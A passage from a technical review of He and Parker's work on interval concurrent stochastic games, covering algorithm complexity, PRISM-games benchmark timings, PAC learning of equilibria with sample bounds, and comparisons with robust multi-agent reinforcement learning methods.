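|---|---|---|
| Robust MDP | One sort per action, then a maximum | 10 sorts |
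| Robust turn-based game | One sort per action, then a maximum or minimum | 10 sorts |
| Zero-sum interval CSG | One sort per joint action, then a linear program | 100 sorts, 1 linear program |
| Nonzero-sum interval CSG | One sort per joint action, then a list of all equilibria and a test of each | 100 sorts, possibly over 1,000 equilibria to test |

For the zero-sum case, He and Parker give the time for one round as O(|S|² |A| log |S| + |S| L), where |A| is the number of joint actions and L is the time to solve one linear program. An ordinary concurrent game requires the same linear programs and also averages over the next states of every joint action, so the intervals add only the sorting, which accounts for the factor log |S|. Some algorithms solve a linear program in polynomial time. The widely used simplex method can take exponential time but is fast on average.

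In the nonzero-sum case, the worst-case time per round is exponential, because a stage game can have exponentially many equilibria. Suppose two players each choose one of n actions and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. It is an equilibrium for both players to mix evenly over the same nonempty set of actions, since each action in the set matches equally often and the others never match. This gives 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, or 3 for two actions and 1,023 for ten. He and Parker's program then has to test each equilibrium under all models by solving an interval MDP for each player.

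The number of rounds equals the time limit if there is one. Without a time limit, some ordinary concurrent games need doubly exponentially many rounds, and these games are a special case of interval games. He and Parker write that the number can be exponential, which understates the worst case.

### Running times in PRISM-games

He and Parker added interval games to PRISM-games and timed the program on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory. They took their benchmarks from Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, and widened every probability other than 0 and 1 by a fixed margin in both directions, usually 0.01. The baseline is the time for the original game with exact probabilities, and the main tables include only runs that finished within two hours. These are some of the zero-sum results:

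| Zero-sum benchmark | States | Exact (seconds) | Intervals (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio against a jammer | 1,623 | 1.39 | 2.94 |
| Two robots, grid of size 12 | 20,450 | 16.22 | 31.73 |
| User-centric network | 104,897 | 3,525.67 | 3,729.40 |
| Aloha protocol | 2,237,981 | 4,669.54 | 4,260.59 |

He and Parker report that zero-sum interval games took at most twice as long to solve as the exact games. The ratio is slightly higher in the jammer row, at 2.1, but the other rows are within the limit. In the Aloha protocol, where users who share a channel wait a random time after a collision, the interval game was faster than the exact one because it took 327 rounds instead of 343.

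The Aloha model is the largest, but it is a weak test of concurrent play. The two sides average 1.00001 and 1.00002 actions per stage game, so fewer than a hundred of its 2.2 million states can give either side more than one action. The user-centric network has about a twentieth as many states but took nearly as long, because one side has up to 16 actions and the other up to 8. A larger version with 714,849 states took about 11 hours with or without intervals.

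Nonzero-sum games show a different pattern:

| Nonzero-sum benchmark | States | Exact (seconds) | Intervals (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots, size 4 | 226 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 2.3 |
| Two robots, size 8 | 3,970 | 1.03 | 54.74 | 53 |
| Two robots, size 12 | 20,450 | 8.55 | 2,895.60 | 339 |
| Aloha with a deadline | 14,230 | 0.45 | 5.13 | 11 |
| Aloha with a deadline | 72,566 | 1.17 | 107.63 | 92 |
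| Aloha with a deadline | 413,035 | 3.96 | 3,306.24 | 835 |
| Medium access | 10,591 | 577.60 | 614.46 | 1.1 |
| Medium access | 33,886 | 1,148.02 | 6,109.14 | 5.3 |

The test of each equilibrium is a likelier cause of the difference than the number of players, which is He and Parker's explanation. They note that the zero-sum problem reduces to a two-player game and the nonzero-sum one to a three-player game. But their program removes nature before it solves the stage games, and in the largest robot and Aloha rows it takes the same number of rounds with and without intervals. The program tests equilibria at every state, and each test solves interval MDPs that span the whole game, so the total work should grow roughly with the square of the number of states. The Aloha times fit this well. From the second row to the third, the number of states grows 5.7-fold and the time for the robust game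 31-fold, while the time for the exact game grows only 3.4-fold.

The slowest nonzero-sum run in the extended results used a grid of size 8 where only one robot has a time limit. Intervals raised its running time from 17.5 seconds to over five hours. He and Parker report that they found no every-model equilibrium for another version, in which the robots minimise the total they accumulate on the way to their goals.

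For games with a time limit, the goal is an exact every-model equilibrium, meaning a tolerance of zero. No tolerance is given for the other benchmarks, and there is no report of whether the equilibria were pure. When the tolerance is zero and the intervals are separate, mixed equilibria rarely remain equilibria in every model, so a correct test would leave mostly pure ones.

For games without a time limit, the program's stopping rule has no error bound, so the running times measure how long the program ran, which may differ from how long it needs to reach a given accuracy. When the program stops after fewer rounds on an interval game, it may simply have stopped further from the answer.

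### The size of the margin

The effect of even a 0.01 margin on the value can build up over a long game. In the 12-step robot game, it lowered the best total from 0.49 to 0.40, a loss of 18%. For a radio that must use at least half of its time slots successfully against a jammer, the margin lowers the probability of success from 0.84 to 0.80 with six slots and from 0.77 to 0.71 with twelve. But the loss can stop growing. In a model of investors in a futures market, the value falls from 4.85 to 4.70 whether the game lasts 24, 36 or 48 months, because the extra months no longer change the outcome.

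The same margin is also a larger share of a small probability than of a large one. A margin of 0.01 is 2% of a probability of 0.5 but 20% of a probability of 0.05. The games in He and Parker's work also need positive lower bounds on the uncertain probabilities, so the margin must be smaller than the smallest of them, which is 0.05 for the robots.

When He and Parker varied the margin in the robot game with two time limits, the program was often fastest for very small margins and for margins near the maximum, and slower in between. They suggest that a wider margin slows each round by giving nature more choices, but reduces the number of rounds by evening out the values of the states. This can't explain the robot result, because the time limit fixes the number of rounds, and the sorting takes the same time for any margin. The number of equilibria to test, or the time each test takes, is a more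 plausible reason, but He and Parker don't report either.

### Learning the odds from play

The benchmarks supply the margin, but in practice it has to come from data. In their second paper, on learning, He and Parker calculate how much data is enough. Their method is "probably approximately correct" (PAC): with probability at least 1 − δ, its answer is within a tolerance ε of the correct one. The learner knows the states, actions and rewards of a two-player game and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

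For every state and joint action, the learner keeps the observed frequencies of the next states and a confidence set around them. After n observations, the set contains every distribution whose probabilities differ from these frequencies by at most

√( (2/n) · ln((2^|S| − 2)/δ′) )

in total, where δ′ is the chance that the true distribution lies outside the set. The single-attempt runner and guard game has three states. With δ′ = 0.05, fifty trials of the same pair of choices fix the runner's chance only to within 0.22 in either direction. A margin of 0.01, as in the benchmarks, takes about 24,000 trials. The method also needs all the sets to be right at every moment of the learning, so it makes δ′ much smaller, and the number of trials rises to about 160,000 for each of the four joint actions.

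He and Parker then bound the effect of these errors on the players' payoffs. If d is the largest radius of any confidence set, the distribution over states can be off by at most h · d after h steps. Adding this up over a game of H steps with rewards of at most R gives a bound of Δ = ½ · R · H² · d on the error in a player's payoff. The learner works as follows:

1. Build the confidence sets from all observations so far.
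2. If Δ is larger than ε/4, play more games to collect data and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, search the robust game for an every-model equilibrium with tolerance ε and the highest total payoff.
4. Return this profile or, if there is none, declare that the true game has no exact equilibrium.

If the search succeeds, the profile it finds is also an equilibrium of the true game with tolerance ε, because the true game is one of the models in the set. The profile's total payoff is within ε of the best exact equilibrium's, if one exists.

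### The Nash margin and the certificate

To justify the negative answer, He and Parker define the Nash margin of a profile as the smallest difference, over all players, states and alternative strategies, between what a player gets by following the profile and what it would get by switching. Suppose that the doubtful door works 90% of the time, the runner goes left with probability 0.49 and the guard watches left with probability 0.64. The guard could lower the runner's chance from 0.436 to 0.404 by always watching left, and the runner would gain less by switching, so the margin is about −0.032. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when its margin is zero. The margin is never positive, because a player's alternatives include its current strategy, but parts of the paper read as if an equilibrium could have a positive one.

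For a fixed profile, a player's payoffs under any two models in the set differ by at most 2Δ. The player's gain from switching is the difference between two such payoffs, so it varies by at most 4Δ across the set. At an exact equilibrium of the true game, no player could therefore gain more than 4Δ by switching under any model in the set. When learning ends, 4Δ is at most ε. If no profile in the robust game meets the tolerance ε, this certifies that the true game has no exact equilibrium.

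This reasoning is correct only if the search never misses a profile. He and Parker assume this in their proof, but their program for interval games lists only exact equilibria of the stage games, so it can miss approximate ones.

The same comparison shows that the certificate should rarely appear. He and Parker state that every finite game has an approximate equilibrium for any positive tolerance. An equilibrium with tolerance η in the true game has tolerance at most 4Δ + η across the set. So once 4Δ is strictly below ε, a profile with small enough η always passes, and a perfect search would find one. Yet in their *Cyclic Preferences* benchmark, the learner issued the certificate in all ten runs. If the error bound holds for this game, then either it has no approximate equilibrium among strategies that depend only on the state, or the search missed one. In the second case the answer would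 still be right, because the game is built to have no exact equilibrium of this kind, but the certificate would not prove it.

### How many games the learner has to play

A learner can only estimate the transition probabilities of a joint action by reaching a state where the players can choose it, and neither player controls the joint action alone. The method of He and Parker therefore has one central learner choose for both players during learning. At each stage, the learner solves a robust MDP that rewards it for reaching any joint action it has not yet tried often enough, assuming the worst model in the current set. This suits an engineer who owns both robots or has a simulator of both, but not a runner who wants to learn from real encounters, since the guard has no reason to help.

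Up to logarithmic factors, the number of games needed is at most

R² H⁴ |S|² |A| / (p · ε²)

Each pair of a state and a joint action needs about R² H⁴ |S| / ε² observations, and there are up to |S| · |A| such pairs. Here p is the probability that two cooperating players reach the hardest-to-reach pair in a single game.

He and Parker define p by the worst model that has the same possible transitions as the true game. In the runner's two-attempt game, the second attempt happens only if the first one fails, and a model with the same possible transitions can give failure any positive probability, however small. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes p equal to 0 and the bound infinite. Their program gives every possible transition a probability of at least 0.00001, which makes p positive but possibly so small that the bound is 100,000 times what it would be for p = 1.

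The experiments used six small games, each with ten runs. In every game with an exact equilibrium, the learned profile achieved the same total payoff as the exact solution. The learner's own estimate of the total was off by at most about 0.003 where it was finite, far less than the tolerance of 0.1. He and Parker also compared four ways of exploring, with a tolerance of 0.2. The table gives the number of games played, in millions:

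| Exploration | Safe vs. Risky | Traffic Merge | Cyclic Preferences | Delayed Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (worst case) | 5.90 | 6.90 | 18.41 | 42.95 |
| Optimistic (best case) | 5.90 | 6.90 | 18.41 | 43.15 |
| Least-tried pair first | 6.09 | 16.22 | 19.07 | 44.92 |
| Random joint actions | 11.61 | 7.02 | 46.84 | 730.09 |

Planning where to explore helps most in *Delayed Coordination*, where the players must coordinate several moves to make progress and random play uses 17 times as many games as planned exploration. Pessimistic and optimistic plans use almost the same number of games. The pessimistic rule mainly helps with the proof, which needs a lower bound on the chance of reaching new pairs in the true game.

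He and Parker then increased one parameter of *Safe vs. Risky* at a time. The number of games grew as the horizon to the power 3.94 and as 1/ε to the power 2.11, close to the exponents of 4 and 2 in the bound. It grew more slowly than the bound in the number of states (exponent 1.44 instead of 2) and slightly more slowly in the number of joint actions (0.89 instead of 1).

These exponents allow a rough comparison with the computing times. The smallest robot benchmark has 226 states, up to nine joint actions and four steps, while *Safe vs. Risky* has four states, four joint actions and three steps. If the same growth held up to the robot benchmark's size, learning that game to a tolerance of 0.2 would take more than ten billion games, whereas solving it with known intervals took 0.6 seconds.

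The learner needs much of this data because it treats every probability as a separate unknown. In the robot example from the PRISM slides, a robot moving diagonally is always pushed off course with the same probability q. A learner who knew this could pool the diagonal moves of both robots and estimate q to within 0.01 from tens of thousands of moves. Separate intervals simplify the Bellman equation, but they prevent this pooling.

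### When there are more players

The bound grows linearly with the number of joint actions, but each new player multiplies that number. Two players with ten actions each have 100 joint actions, three have 1,000 and six have a million. Each joint action's confidence set needs its own observations, and a program that solves the game must do one sort per joint action in every round. Researchers in multi-agent learning call this the curse of multiagency.

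Shi and others avoid the curse of multiagency in *Breaking the curse of multiagency in robust multi-agent reinforcement learning* by no longer letting nature choose the odds for each joint action. Instead, for each of a player's own actions, nature may shift the average odds, given how the others currently behave, by a limited amount. For example, a runner who goes left against a guard who watches left two thirds of the time gets through with probability 0.433. Nature may lower this probability, but it can't set separate odds for when the left door is watched and when it isn't.

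This helps because the runner can observe the average directly by going left repeatedly while the guard follows its mixture. With separate intervals, the runner needs the worst case for each of the guard's actions before averaging, so it must collect data on each joint action. With six players and ten actions each, there are 60 averages to estimate at each state, compared with a million joint actions. Shi and others prove that the amount of data then grows only polynomially with the number of players. Jiao and Li later reduced that amount to the theoretical minimum, up to logarithmic factors.

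Both methods assume a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and joint action, so they don't have to explore. With many players, they find only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random source recommends actions and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. A correlated equilibrium also requires that no player gain by disobeying after seeing the recommendation. In two-player zero-sum games, Jiao and Li's method finds a worst-case equilibrium with the same amount of data.

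Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) don't use the simulator in *Online Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainties*. Their players learn while playing the real game, and the paper bounds their regret, the total shortfall over the learning period. He and Parker's method gives a guarantee only for the final profile, not for losses during learning. Farhat and colleagues also look for worst-case equilibria, which exist in these games, so they don't need a certificate for the case where no equilibrium exists.

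Learning from the real game is harder in a robust problem than in an ordinary one, because the worst-case model may often lead to states that the real game seldom visits. If the left door almost never jams in reality but nature can make it jam half the time, the robust value depends heavily on what happens after a jam, which the players have hardly ever seen.
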